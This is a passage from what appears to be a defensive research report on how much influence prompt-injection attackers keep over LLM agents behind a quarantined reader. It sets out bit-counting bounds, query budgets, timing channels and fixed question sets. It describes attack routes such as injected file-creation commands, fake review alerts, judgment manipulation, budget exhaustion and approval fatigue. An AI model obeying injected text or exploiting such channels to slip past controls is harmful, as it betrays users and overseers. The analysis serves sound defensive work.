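The last row is by far the least realistic. An attacker can probably slow the reader by giving it more to work through, but can't control the reply time to the second on a busy server. If the attacker could reliably produce only a fast or a slow reply, the times would add 10 bits instead of 59 to the 23.2. The estimate for failures is more plausible, since text that triggers a refusal or exhausts the reader's time limit may do so fairly consistently.

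The session figure is the relevant one for most attacks. The agent decides what to do about an issue from that issue's transcript, so one stranger's text can contribute at most 74 bits to the decision. The daily figure adds up the influence of up to fifty people, who are usually unconnected. An attacker who files all fifty issues gets fifty separate choices of up to 74 bits each, but can't combine them into a single 3,700-bit choice.

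The daily figure matters if something connects the sessions. An agent that keeps notes from one issue to the next is in effect running one long session, so an early issue can influence how it treats a later one. Actions can also add up without notes. For example, fifty small code changes might each look harmless but together weaken a check. In both cases, the count should start from the last time someone trustworthy reviewed the agent's notes or the code.

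### Seconds and questions

The daily figure of 3,700 bits averages about 0.043 bits per second (3,700 ÷ 86,400), less than half the rate above which the Orange Book asks for auditing. But if a session lasts two minutes, the agent receives the 74 bits at about 0.62 bits per second, well above that rate. The result depends on whether the developer averages over a day or over the session, and neither rate describes the danger, because a 74-bit transcript influences the agent in the same way whether it took two minutes or two hours to collect. The small message criterion fits better because it is based on the length of the message.

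The number of questions limits how much an attacker can signal in a session, because the attacker can signal only when the agent asks something. In an operating system, the sender can keep signalling for as long as both programs run, so the leak depends on time. Adding a delay to each reply, a standard way to slow a covert channel, would therefore make the agent slower without reducing the number of bits the attacker can send per session.

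A language model's context is the same whether a reply took one second or fifty, so reply times can affect the agent only if the software around it turns them into text or into a decision. This happens when a log line includes a duration, when a time limit produces an error, or when parallel answers appear in the order they arrive. If the agent questions ten readers about ten issues at once, the order of the replies can carry up to 21.8 bits. Someone who wrote only one of the issues can change only the position of their own reply, which can carry up to 3.32 bits. The software can remove this channel by waiting for all ten replies and listing them in the order of the questions.

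An operating-system channel also has a receiver built to decode it, whereas the privileged agent reacts to the ordinary meaning of what it sees. A refusal may lead it to skip an issue, and repeated timeouts may lead the controller to ask the user for help. The covert bits in the estimate are therefore probably less useful to an attacker than the same number of bits in the answers, but a developer can't rely on this without knowing how the agent responds to each kind of failure.

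Auditing is much easier for an agent than for an operating system, because the controller handles every answer, error and retry. It can keep a complete record of what reached the agent, including signals too slight to notice at the time, but the record can't show whether an attacker chose those signals.

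## What a given number of bits lets an attacker do

### A receiver that isn't an accomplice

A covert channel in an operating system needs two cooperating programs. In Moskowitz and Kang's database example, the high-level program votes on an update, and the low-level program reads "accepted" as 0 and "rejected" as 1. To any other user, a rejection means only that the update failed. These two programs can use it to send a bit because their author chose the code in advance.

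The answers to 40 five-way questions can carry enough bits for a 14-character shell command, but a privileged agent reads them as facts about a bug report and has no code or reason to turn them into letters. So an attacker can't normally use the answers to send the agent hidden text, and the number of bits needed to spell out a command is a poor guide to the danger.

The same difference makes very short messages more dangerous. An accomplice learns nothing from one bit unless both sides have agreed what it means, but the agent's question already determines what the answer means. If the agent asks the reader whether a stranger's proposed code change is safe and merges it when the answer is "yes", a single answer can put an attacker's code into the project. The code doesn't count toward the bits the attacker uses, because it goes from the submission to the repository without passing through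 the agent's context.

The small message criterion asks whether a channel can pass a short but damaging message, whatever its capacity. It is a better test here than bit rate, because the damaging message is one bit long and does the same harm whether it takes a second or a week to arrive. *Analyzing Covert Channels*, a set of UC Davis lecture slides, rates a channel of one bit per hour as "probably harmless in most circumstances", but an agent that reviewed one change an hour in this way would run at that rate.

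Errors also matter less to an attacker than to an accomplice, who learns nothing from a bit that is right only half the time. An agent that merged changes based on such a bit would accept half of the harmful ones. An attacker whose text gets a "yes" only 30% of the time can also try again. If the attempts are independent, ten give a 97% chance of getting at least one harmful change merged.

Clarkson and Schneider's measure of contamination deliberately ignores these consequences. In one of their examples, a program outputs a trusted value paired with an untrusted one. The user could ignore the untrusted value, but it still counts as contamination, because Clarkson and Schneider measure the amount of contaminant in the output, "not what the user does with the output".

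### Transcripts and courses of action

The number of possible transcripts limits what the agent can do, because the untrusted text can affect the agent only through the transcript. Apart from variation due to its own randomness, an agent with 40 possible transcripts has at most 40 courses of action in a given task.

Each of these courses of action may be long and could include a thousand-line patch. But the agent writes those lines, and the attacker chooses only which of the 40 patches the agent writes. When the agent's random choices vary from run to run, more than 40 patches may appear over many runs. The attacker still chooses among only 40 transcripts, each of which makes some patches more likely than others.

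An agent may have far fewer courses of action than there are possible transcripts, because many transcripts will lead it to do the same thing and its tools may allow only a few outcomes. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses the same idea to limit what a model under attack can leak. Nobody can reliably analyse the model's own output, so fixed software reduces each output to one of a limited set of values. The most an output can then leak, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values in the set. Similarly, if an agent can only give an issue one of six labels, the issue's author has at most 2.58 bits of influence over the result, even if the agent asked twenty yes/no questions first.

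An agent with few possible courses of action can still do serious harm. The agent that merges or rejects a change has only two, and one of them may be disastrous. Another agent may have a million courses of action, none of which does serious harm. To learn anything about harm from the number of courses of action, a developer also needs to know how often the agent does harm when no attacker is choosing the answers.

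### A bound from random answers

The bound in this section is original to this report. It compares a reader the attacker controls with a reader that ignores the text and picks each answer uniformly at random from the answer set.

Take a session of k questions with n possible answers each. The random reader produces any given transcript with probability 1/nᵏ. Let h be the probability that the agent commits some harmful act, such as emailing a password file to a stranger, after the transcript most likely to cause it. The random reader hits on that transcript once in nᵏ sessions on average, so

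P(harm with random answers) ≥ h ÷ nᵏ.

A controlled reader can do no better than produce the worst transcript every time, so

P(harm with a controlled reader) ≤ h.

Putting the two together gives

P(harm with a controlled reader) ≤ nᵏ × P(harm with random answers).

If the agent makes random choices of its own, the argument holds for each possible set of choices, so it also holds on average. If the answer sets differ in size or the session can end early, nᵏ becomes the largest product of answer-set sizes along any path through the tree.

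With ten yes/no questions, an attacker can make an action at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it would be with random answers. If the agent emails the password file in one session in a million when the answers are random, an attacker can raise that to at most about one in a thousand. If the rate with random answers is already one in a thousand, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so the bound doesn't restrict the attacker.

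The factor is also an upper limit, and a particular attacker may gain much less. Suppose a reader that answers at random causes harm in about one session in a thousand. If that is because one of the 1,024 transcripts always causes harm, an attacker who controls the reader succeeds every time. If instead every transcript causes harm one time in a thousand, controlling the answers gains the attacker nothing.

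The same factor appears in the "miracle" theorem that Mestel cites, where 10 bits of min-entropy capacity multiply an adversary's expected gain by at most 1,024. But the theorem's baseline is the best an adversary can do without seeing the output, while the baseline here is the harm an agent does when its answers are meaningless.

### When the bound applies

The random reader must be able to return everything the attacker could make the agent see, including any failure the agent can notice, and it must return each failure as often as any other answer. Adding one failure code to each of ten yes/no questions raises the factor from 1,024 to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The controller must also enforce the limits on the number of questions and the size of the answer sets, or an attacker could steer the session onto a longer path than the tests covered.

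The agent's environment must be the same in both cases. A baseline from one repository may not hold for another, and a new version of the model needs a new baseline. If the attacker can also plant a file that the agent will read, the tests must include that file.

For the bound to be useful, random answers must also rarely cause the harmful act. An agent that merges a change on a single "yes" would merge half of all harmful changes if the answers were random, so the bound does not rule out an attacker succeeding every time.

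### How many test runs the baseline takes

The baseline is simple to measure because a random number generator replaces the reader. The tester doesn't need to write attacks, so the result doesn't depend on how inventive the tester is. But the tests need a great many runs.

If an act happens with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in m runs is (1 − p)ᵐ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/p. The table shows how many runs a developer would need, all without a harmful act, to be 95% confident that a controlled reader can succeed in at most 1% of sessions.

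| Session | Factor | Highest acceptable baseline | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iskhakov's four questions | 40 | 1 in 4,000 | about 12,000 |
| Ten yes/no questions | 1,024 | 1 in 102,400 | about 307,000 |
| Ten yes/no questions with a failure code | 59,049 | 1 in 5.9 million | about 17.7 million |
| Twenty yes/no questions | 1,048,576 | 1 in 105 million | about 314 million |

A developer who can accept a 10% success rate needs a tenth as many runs, or about 30,700 for ten yes/no questions. Testing each transcript separately doesn't reduce the original number of runs. Giving the agent each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers 299 times takes 306,176 runs and supports the same conclusion, though it shows more clearly which answers are dangerous. A single run of each transcript would be enough to clear the agent only if it always acted the same way on the same transcript.

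A determined developer could therefore run this kind of test for four short questions, and possibly for ten if each run is cheap, but not for twenty. The test is also infeasible for the bug-fixing handoff, which has a ceiling of about 177 bits.

### The same count in data analysis

Statisticians face a similar problem when they reuse data. An analyst often sets aside some data, called a holdout set, to check whether a finding is real. If the analyst uses the result of each check to choose the next idea, the later ideas gradually come to fit chance patterns in that holdout set.

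*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bounds the probability of a misleading analysis by counting the possible earlier results. If k bits are enough to describe all the results so far, the analyst's next step can depend on the data in at most 2ᵏ ways. If any analysis fixed in advance would mislead on at most a fraction β of randomly drawn datasets, the analysis the analyst chooses misleads with a probability of at most 2ᵏ × β. This bound holds however the analyst uses the earlier results, and over a series of steps the counts for each step multiply.

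The argument doesn't carry over directly, because the attacker picks the untrusted text, which isn't random. But the agent's own choices can take the place of the random data. A controlled reader bases its answers on what the agent's questions reveal about those choices. Dwork and colleagues' proof adds up the probability of a bad result over every possible output. For an agent, the corresponding sum over all nᵏ sets of answers is nᵏ times the average, which is the rate of harm with random answers. The random-answer bound therefore applies their argument to agents.

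Mutual information, the average quantity behind Shannon capacity, can't replace the number of possible outputs. Take a bad event that would happen once in a million times if the output and the data were unrelated. If the output has only 1,024 possible values, the event's probability is at most about 0.1%. If an analyst knows only that the mutual information is 10 bits, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' paper allows a probability of 25%.

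### Choosing from what is already there

An attacker needs far fewer bits to identify harmful material that already exists than to write it out. At 6.57 bits per character, a harmful script of 1,000 characters would take 6,570 bits to write. If the script is already one of 4,096 files in the repository, 12 bits can identify it.

The bug-fixing handoff contains pointers of this kind, because it identifies files by number. The privileged agent's clean copy of the repository excludes the reader's changes but includes every change accepted from earlier contributors. If the agent opens a file that contains hidden instructions, it reads them as free text, and the answer set no longer limits the attacker. The same could happen with any answer that selects something for the agent to read, such as another issue or a page of documentation.

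The risk depends on who could have written the options an answer can select, as well as on how many there are. Letting an answer select one of 4,096 files that a trusted person has reviewed is much safer than letting it select one of eight pages that anyone can edit.

Tools can also serve as harmful material. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' long-term memory, controls which values may enter a sensitive tool call. It lists as a remaining weakness that this doesn't authorise the call itself, so a tool that takes no arguments passes automatically. If an agent has a command that publishes the current version of a program, one wrong "yes" may be enough to run it.

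Values that are safe separately can be harmful together. *PerMIT* approves each value for use with a particular tool and keeps the approval indefinitely, but it doesn't check combinations. For example, a company's mailing list may be an acceptable recipient for an email, and its payroll file an acceptable attachment for some emails. An attacker who can influence both choices needs only a few bits to send the payroll file to the whole mailing list.

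### What the attack tests covered

Jacob and colleagues attacked each of their three agents with and without the defence. For the bug-fixing test, they used 180 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues with tests that check whether a fix works. They selected these from 300 issues by removing feature requests, setting 52 issues aside for development and dropping three that caused errors. The bug-fixing agents used GPT-5.2, and the others used GPT-4o.

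| Agent | Attacker's goal | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks solved, undefended | Tasks solved, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Create an unrelated file | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |
| Calendar | Reveal private event details | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Shopping | Turn the agent away from a product | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |

With the defence, the bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer tasks. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to real bug reports relying on ordinary language, much of which the handoff can't express.

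For the bug-fixing attack, Jacob and colleagues added the same instruction to the end of every report. It told the agent to create a file called pipipi.py, and the attack counted as successful if the file appeared in the final patch. The handoff has no field in which a reader could ask for a new file, so the defended agent never received the request. Jacob and colleagues say the design already guarantees this result and that they ran the tests to verify it.

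This result is good evidence that the separation stops ordinary injected commands. But the attacker didn't try to use the handoff's 177 bits, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do by choosing the reader's answers, or how that influence grows with more answers. The calendar agent could exchange several emails with the attacker, but the attacker sent the same message every time. A test of accumulation would need to give the attacker a goal that the handoff can express, such as getting the agent to edit a particular file, and measure how the success rate changes as the reader returns more regions of code.

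The shopping test comes closest, because the attacker's goal could have reached the agent as a low review score. One randomly chosen review included a false alert that the product was a banned substance and an order to go back to the previous page. The defended agent saw only the median scores and the number of reviews, and a single review can barely change a median.

None of the tests covered false information, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their definition of prompt injection. A well-written bug report that blames the wrong file could steer the agent without containing a hidden instruction.

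### Steering a judgment without an instruction

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call this kind of attack judgment manipulation. In their example, an agent reviews a scientific paper that includes the claim that leading experts consider it the best work in its field. The claim contains no instruction, but it may make the review more favourable.

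They define the missing protection, Judgment Integrity, with an equation. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on the user's request q after reading the untrusted data d. Let δ be any added text that wouldn't change the answer of someone who reasoned correctly. Judgment Integrity requires that

J(q, d with δ added) = J(q, d).

Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL, whose interpreter tracks where data came from, as giving full protection against injected instructions and forbidden data flows but no protection to judgments. A biased review breaks none of CaMeL's rules, because the agent makes only the calls it was supposed to make.

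A ceiling in bits limits the influence of everything in the text, including honest and relevant facts, while Judgment Integrity allows relevant facts any amount of influence and irrelevant text none. A reviewer that returns only "accept" or "reject" has the smallest ceiling a useful answer can have, yet flattery could change its decision every time. Judgment Integrity better describes what a user wants, but it is much harder to enforce, because deciding which sentences are irrelevant takes the same good judgment that the attacker is trying to distort.

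### Limiting information and limiting harm

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues more generally that a limit on information need not limit harm. It starts from Lampson's example, in which a customer gives confidential data to a service program and the program's owner then receives a bill. The program can hide some of the data in the amount of the bill. The customer's only guarantee is that the leak can't exceed the capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills.

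An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging facts first, but a program that can reason about its goals may do so. It can pick one fact, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and use the bill to signal only that. If the program's owner can work out which fact it would choose, the program doesn't need to communicate its choice, and one bit may cause most of the damage.

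Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on capacity supports a claim about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The two sides don't share enough knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the information content of the most harmful fact.

His argument is about leaks of secrets, but it also applies to a quarantined reader. A reader that follows an attacker's goal can choose its answers strategically. The privileged agent isn't colluding with the reader, but they need no agreement because the reader can see from the question exactly what its answer will decide. A yes/no answer always has enough capacity to settle a yes/no decision.

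The limit does help when the harm depends on many details. To make an agent pay into a particular bank account with a ten-digit number, an attacker has to specify 33.2 bits. Ten yes/no answers can select at most 1,024 of the ten billion possible numbers, and the agent is unlikely to read the answers as digits. The limit doesn't help if the attacker's account is already in the user's list of payees, because a few bits can then select it.

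Schroeder de Witt's paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no new experiments. He acknowledges that earlier work on information flow already weighed leaks by their value to an adversary. He also cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions without discussing them. If the privileged agent and the reader run on the same model, they may share habits that could work as a code. The agent would still need a reason to look for a hidden message, and the threat model used here assumes it has none. If that assumption failed, the agent would become an accomplice, and the answers could carry hidden text.

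He proposes designing systems so that whatever communication remains can't cause unacceptable harm. For example, the agent that reviews code changes could recommend a merge but not carry one out. The attacker would have as many bits of influence over the agent as before, but the worst result of a false "yes" would be a bad recommendation, which a person could still reject.

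## Query budgets

A query budget caps the number of questions or answer bits an agent may use before it must stop or ask a person. Iskhakov's design has no such cap. Adding one takes little software, but the developer has to decide what counts against the budget and when the count resets.

### A counter outside both models

The controller can keep the count, because every question and answer passes through it and it contains no model. A session then runs as follows:

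1. The privileged agent submits a question and its answer set.
2. The counter works out how many different outcomes the agent could see, including failures. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the charge.
3. If the charge exceeds the remaining budget, the counter rejects the question before the reader receives it.
4. Otherwise, the counter deducts the charge and passes the question on.
5. When the budget can't cover the next question, the controller ends the questioning. It hands the issue to a person or applies a fixed default, such as leaving the issue open with a label that asks for review.

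*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, puts its budget accountant in the trusted part of the system, which contains no language models, on the principle that a prompt can't enforce a security property. It also recommends reserving 5–10% of a session's budget for the final report and labelling any work that the budget cut short. The label also matters when an agent questions a reader, because without it an issue the agent stopped asking about looks the same as one in which it found nothing wrong.

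A budget of B bits allows at most 2ᴮ transcripts, however the agent mixes large and small answer sets. A reader that picks every answer uniformly at random produces each transcript with probability 1 divided by the product of the sizes of the answer sets in that transcript. The budget keeps this product at or below 2ᴮ, so every transcript has a probability of at least 1/2ᴮ. The probabilities add up to 1, so there can't be more than 2ᴮ transcripts.

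The counter can multiply the numbers of possible answers instead of adding their logarithms. Rounding each question's bits up to a whole number also keeps the limit, but wastes some of the budget. A five-way question would use 3 bits instead of 2.32, so a 10-bit budget would cover three of them instead of four.

B bits of answers can multiply the chance of harm by at most 2ᴮ compared with random answers. If an agent does harm in one in a million sessions with random answers, it could receive 13.3 bits before the limit on its chance of harm reached 1%.

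### Why the counter charges bits

A cap of ten questions allows at most 10 bits if the questions are yes/no, but up to 120 bits if each answer picks one of 4,096 files. The cap also gives the agent a reason to write longer lists, because each answer can then carry more. The bug-fixing handoff described earlier would count as a single question, although it can carry about 177 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin similarly complain that most papers on attacks against language models plot success against the number of queries and ignore how much each reply reveals.

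An agent with a 10-bit budget can't ask the reader to choose among 4,096 files even once, because the answer takes 12 bits. Splitting the choice into which of 16 folders contains the bug (4 bits) and then which of its 256 files (8 bits) uses the same 12. The agent saves bits only if it asks for the folder and then searches the files itself, using the repository's own tests.

### Retries, refusals and errors

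The bit count must also include any failures the agent can see. With one failure code, a yes/no question has three possible outcomes and counts as 1.58 bits, so a 10-bit budget covers six questions instead of ten. If the controller ends the session at the first failure, the counter can add 1 bit per question and 1 extra bit for the whole session, because stopping early never adds more than 1 bit.

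A refusal should count against the budget because an attacker can use it to pass information to the agent. Suppose the counter adds 1 bit for each "yes" or "no" and nothing for a refusal, with a budget of 10 bits and a limit of 20 questions. The attacker can choose which questions the reader refuses, so about 320 million transcripts are possible. That is 28.3 bits, nearly three times the budget.

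When the agent sees each failed attempt, every retry should count as a new question. When the controller retries without telling the agent, the retries should not count against the agent's budget but should have a fixed limit of their own. If hidden retries did count and the agent could see its remaining budget, it could work out how many retries there had been, which would make the budget a covert channel.

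The counter should also include anything the agent sees before its first question. The comment count and the issue's exact length can together carry about 21 bits, so a developer with a budget of 10 would probably hide both.

### Fifty issues at 10 bits each

Suppose an attacker files 50 issues and the agent may spend 10 bits on each.

If the sessions are separate, the attacker gets 50 tries at 10 bits each. Under the random-answer bound, each try can raise the risk by a factor of up to 1,024, and 50 tries can multiply it by at most another 50. The combined factor is at most 51,200, equivalent to 15.6 bits in a single session. If an agent does harm once in a million sessions when the answers are random, the probability that it does harm at least once in the 50 sessions is at most about 5%.

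If the agent keeps notes from one issue to the next, all 50 transcripts, up to 500 bits in total, can affect what it does about the last issue. The corresponding factor is 2⁵⁰⁰, so the bound no longer restricts the attacker. A real attacker would still find it very hard to use all 500 bits, because it would have to predict how the agent turns answers into notes.

A developer whose agent needs some memory can limit the size of that memory. If the controller lets the agent carry forward only one of 64 fixed values, earlier issues can contribute at most 6 bits. A decision about the current issue then depends on at most 16 bits, however many issues came before it.

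### Who shares a budget

The 10-bit budget could apply to a session, an issue, an author, a repository or the agent's memory. Each choice leaves the attacker a different way to get more than 10 bits.

| Unit | What shares one budget | How an attacker gets more |
|---|---|---|
| Session | One run of the agent | Make the agent run again on the same issue, for example by editing it |
| Issue | Every session that reads the issue | File more issues |
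| Author | Every issue from one account | Open more accounts |
| Repository | Every issue in the project | File issues in another repository that the same agent handles |
| Agent memory | Everything the agent has learned since someone cleared or reviewed its notes | Wait for a reset that leaves the notes in place |

The memory is the right unit for limiting what one decision can depend on. The other units limit how often one person can try. A counter can count the same answer against several budgets at once and stop when any of them runs out. If a reader sees text from several people together, the counter should count the full answer against each person's budget, because any one of them may have controlled the answer.

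Per-author budgets work only as well as the system can identify authors. An attacker with 50 accounts gets 50 budgets. A project could make all new accounts share one budget, but then a single attacker could use it up and shut out honest newcomers. It could also give larger budgets to accounts with a long record of useful contributions, but a patient attacker can build such a record or take over an account that has one.

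A budget that resets on a schedule has a similar weakness. Ten bits a day for 30 days is 300 bits, and if the agent's notes survive each reset, all 300 can affect the same decision. A reset is safe only after a trusted person has cleared or reviewed the notes. Clicking "continue" when the budget runs out also resets it, so five clicks turn a 10-bit session into a 60-bit one.

### Using up the budget on purpose

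An attacker can also try to exhaust the budget. The agent writes the questions, so the attacker can't use up the budget directly, but answers such as "other" and "can't tell" may lead the agent to keep asking. If each issue has its own budget, this mostly harms the attacker's own issue. But if all issues share a budget of 100 bits a day, ten junk issues that use 10 bits each would leave nothing for a genuine report of a security flaw.

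*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a formal example with a budget of tool calls. An assistant reads the user's calendar and a password reset code, then a stranger's email, and replies with the calendar if the email asks for a meeting. A monitor allows one outgoing message per run. The email asks for both a meeting and the reset code, and the model obeys. The message containing the code uses up the budget, so the monitor, which limits only the number of messages, blocks the legitimate reply.

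In a second version of the example, the assistant sends the calendar before it reads the email. The legitimate message uses up the budget, and the monitor then blocks every message requested in the email. A question-and-answer agent must read the answers before it acts, but it can ask its most important questions first. An attacker who prolongs the session then cuts off only the less important ones.

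The agent's default when its query budget runs out matters as much as the budget's size. If a code-reviewing agent accepts any change it has found no fault in, an attacker can get a bad change accepted by making it waste its questions. If it rejects the change when the budget runs out, the attacker can only block work. The default should therefore be the outcome that does the least harm when an attacker triggers it.

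A budget that is too small sends honest issues to the default as well. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, estimates its budgets from runs without an attacker. It does this separately for each model and each kind of work, using five sets of tasks that include airline, retail and telecom services. A developer could set a bit budget in the same way, for example at a level that covers 95% of honest issues. With 50 honest issues a day, two or three would then go to a person. This method estimates how many bits honest work needs, which may be far more than is safe.

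### Repeated approvals

If the agent hands over to a person when its query budget runs out, the attacker can try to influence that person. Fifty issues that each exhaust their budget produce 50 requests for a decision. Suppose a reviewer catches a bad request 95% of the time (an invented figure) and judges each request independently. If all 50 requests are bad, the chance that at least one gets through is about 92%. Reviewers may also become less careful as the requests pile up.

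A person who approves a request that says only "Continue?" grants more bits without knowing what the agent will do with them, so it's safer to ask about the exact action. Ma and Schmid (2026) describe a way to enforce this in *SecureClaw*. The agent first proposes an action, and trusted software computes a code from the action's details, such as the recipient, the channel and the version of any attached file. An approval works only once, for a limited time, and only for a request with the same code. If the agent changes the recipient after the approval, the request is rejected.

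SecureClaw answers a rejected request with a message from a fixed set of templates, such as a suggestion to save a draft and ask for approval. On 50 tasks from the Agent Security Bench benchmark, this raised the share of tasks solved from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded with or without the templates. A system could use the same kind of fixed fallback when a query budget runs out. The tests didn't measure how well people review approval requests, because the test software automatically confirmed any request that the policy already allowed.

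### SecureClaw's sum over reads

SecureClaw also has a formal result that resembles a budget. It keeps sensitive data in a trusted store and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary of each item. Ma and Schmid ask how well an attacker who fully controls the agent could tell which of two sets of secrets the store holds. They measure this by the attacker's advantage, which is 0 if the summaries reveal nothing and 1 if the attacker can always tell. For m authorised reads,

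advantage ≤ min(1, Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) + a term for guessing reference numbers.

Each Δ is the statistical distance between the summaries that the two secrets would produce in that read. The proof changes the secrets one read at a time. Each change can alter the attacker's behaviour by at most the Δ of that read, so changing all the secrets alters it by at most the sum of the Δs. The guessing term is negligible because reference numbers have at least 128 random bits.

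Ma and Schmid measured Δ for 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive place. Their summary software contains no randomness, so each pair gives 0 if the summaries are identical and 1 if they differ. Swapping one email address or web link for another gave 0, because the software replaces these with placeholders. Changing the first 512 characters of a text gave 1. The average was 0.287, but Ma and Schmid warn that this is not a worst-case figure. A single read of an email's opening lines can already bring the advantage to 1, so multiplying the average by three reads, which gives 0.86, does not produce a valid limit.

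The theorem adds up the exposure but doesn't limit the number of reads, so it has no equivalent of the counter that stops a session. It also concerns the secrecy of the stored data and doesn't cover how far an attacker's text can steer the agent. A summary can include 512 characters from each text field, or about 3,360 bits per field by the count used here.

Statistical distance would also be a poor unit for a budget on attacker influence, because it can't exceed 1. An attacker who fully controls a single yes/no answer reaches that maximum, and so does one who controls a 177-bit handoff, but a budget in bits would count the first as 1 and the second as 177.

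### Charging only for failed predictions

A method for slowing leaks through timing channels comes closer to an enforced budget. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) put a mitigator between a system and its observers. The mitigator delays each output so that its timing reveals only a limited amount. They show that such mitigators can keep the total leak within any chosen limit, with some loss of speed. Zhang, Askarov and Myers note in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that without a mitigator, the time at which a system sends a network packet can in principle encode unlimited information.

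The mitigator predicts when each output will be ready, using only information that isn't secret. If the output is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the predicted time, so the observer learns nothing from the timing. If the output is late, some information leaks. The mitigator then counts the leak and starts a new period with a longer predicted wait.

Suppose a reader gives 20 replies, and the software predicts a reply time of 2 seconds and doubles it after each failure, up to 64 seconds. There are six possible delays, and they can never decrease from one reply to the next, which allows 53,130 patterns, or 15.7 bits. If the attacker could choose any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60 for each reply, the timing could carry 118 bits.

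The same idea could reduce the number of bits counted against the budget for answers. Before each of 20 yes/no questions, the agent could record the answer it expects, and the controller could end the session at the third surprise. Only 1,351 transcripts would then be possible, so the session could reveal at most 10.4 bits instead of 20. But an agent asks questions because it doesn't know the answers, and an unusual honest report would reach the limit as quickly as an attack. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) raises similar objections to the original method. Real workloads are hard to predict, and the mitigator can't tell harmless variation from a leak, so it slows down both.

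### Composition in differential privacy

Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people, has the best-known budget of this kind. Under this standard, one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. The values of ε for successive queries add up, even if the analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier results. A data holder can therefore set a total ε and stop answering when it runs out.

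The differential-privacy guarantee depends on random noise in every answer, and a controlled reader adds none. If one text always produces "yes" and another always produces "no", no finite ε describes the answer. Even for the reader that errs 10% of the time, "yes" is nine times as likely after one text as after the other, so a differential-privacy budget would assign the answer a factor of 9. Counting outcomes assigns it a factor of 2, because it compares the attacker with a random reader instead of comparing two texts. Counting is therefore simpler here and needs no assumption about the reader's errors.

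### Who enforces a budget now

A brief search found no agent framework from 2026 that enforces a budget on attacker influence, but one may exist. The closest match was *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026), which describes a system for getting a cloud model's help with private documents without uploading them. The system records how much each answer reveals about the document, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and can enforce a cap. The median answer revealed 10 nats, and two-thirds revealed 16 or less, so a cap of 16 barely affected answer quality. But 16 nats is about 23 bits, enough to reveal a six-digit code, and *Answer-Only Disclosure* acknowledges that the cap is too loose to protect a short secret.

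Garby and colleagues come closest to proposing a bit budget for agents in their work on LLMbda, the programming language they used to write Randori. They describe an explicit bit budget as a policy obligation for the people who deploy the agent, and they don't prove a limit on the total number of bits. LLMbda can block a value that an earlier endorsement has already made trusted. This stops one endorsement from feeding another, but it doesn't count separate endorsements, so twenty independent yes/no values would all pass.

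Their tests give some idea of how many fewer tasks an agent would complete with a budget of zero. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, the agent solved 30 of 48 runs of the banking tasks when it could not endorse anything, compared with 36 when it could. With MiMo-v2.5, it solved 26 instead of 31. Some tasks required the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, which is impossible if nothing in the file may influence a payment.

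Only two attacks on Randori succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs, and both replaced the contents of such a file with a different payment request. A budget would not have stopped them, because the account number on a genuine bill may need 33 bits, and a budget large enough for that number is also large enough for the attacker's.

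## Fixed question sets

A query budget limits how much an attacker can convey, but the privileged agent can still ask anything. A developer can also restrict the questions by writing parts of the session before any untrusted text arrives. The more the developer writes in advance, the fewer choices the attacker can influence.

### Four degrees of fixing

A developer can fix the set of allowed answers, such as "yes", "no" and "can't tell", and still let the agent write the questions as it goes. If the software also limits the session to k questions with n possible answers each, the attacker can choose among at most nᵏ transcripts. Nobody can list in advance what those transcripts would mean, because the meaning of a "yes" depends on the question, and the attacker's earlier answers influence which questions the agent asks.

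A developer can also fix the questions, so that the agent chooses from a set pool. Suppose the pool holds 20 yes/no questions and the agent asks ten, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. The attacker can still convey at most 10 bits per session. But there are 184,756 ways to pick ten questions from 20, each with 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a developer who wanted to inspect everything the agent might see would face about 189 million cases. The attacker can also prevent the agent from asking a question. If the agent asks whether a change touches the login code only after the answer "security issue", the attacker can avoid that question by making the text pass for a documentation change.

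If the developer fixes the order too, the agent asks the same ten binary questions for every issue, so only 1,024 transcripts are possible and no answer affects what the agent asks next. The developer can also write branches in advance, so that an answer determines the next question. The agent still decides what to do with the answers, and it may act differently on two runs with the same transcript.

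The strictest design uses a table that assigns an action to each possible transcript. Ordinary software looks up the reader's answers in the table and carries out the matching action. The attacker can always get the worst action in the table, but the developer can read the table to see what that action is.

| What the developer fixes | What the attacker can choose | Limit on influence | How to check for harm |
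|---|---|---|---|
| Answer sets | Answers, and through them the wording of later questions | k log₂ n bits | Run the agent on random answers |
| Answer sets and questions | Answers, and through them which questions the agent asks | k log₂ n bits | Run the agent on random answers |
| Answer sets, questions and order | Answers | k log₂ n bits | Run the agent on every transcript |
| All of these and the actions | One row of the table | log₂ of the number of different actions | Read the table |

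### The same ceiling with known questions

Fixing the questions in advance doesn't lower the ceiling on the attacker's influence if the number and size of the answers stay the same. Iskhakov's agent wrote its four questions one at a time. If a developer put the same four on a form, there would still be 40 possible transcripts, and a reader under the attacker's control could return any of them.

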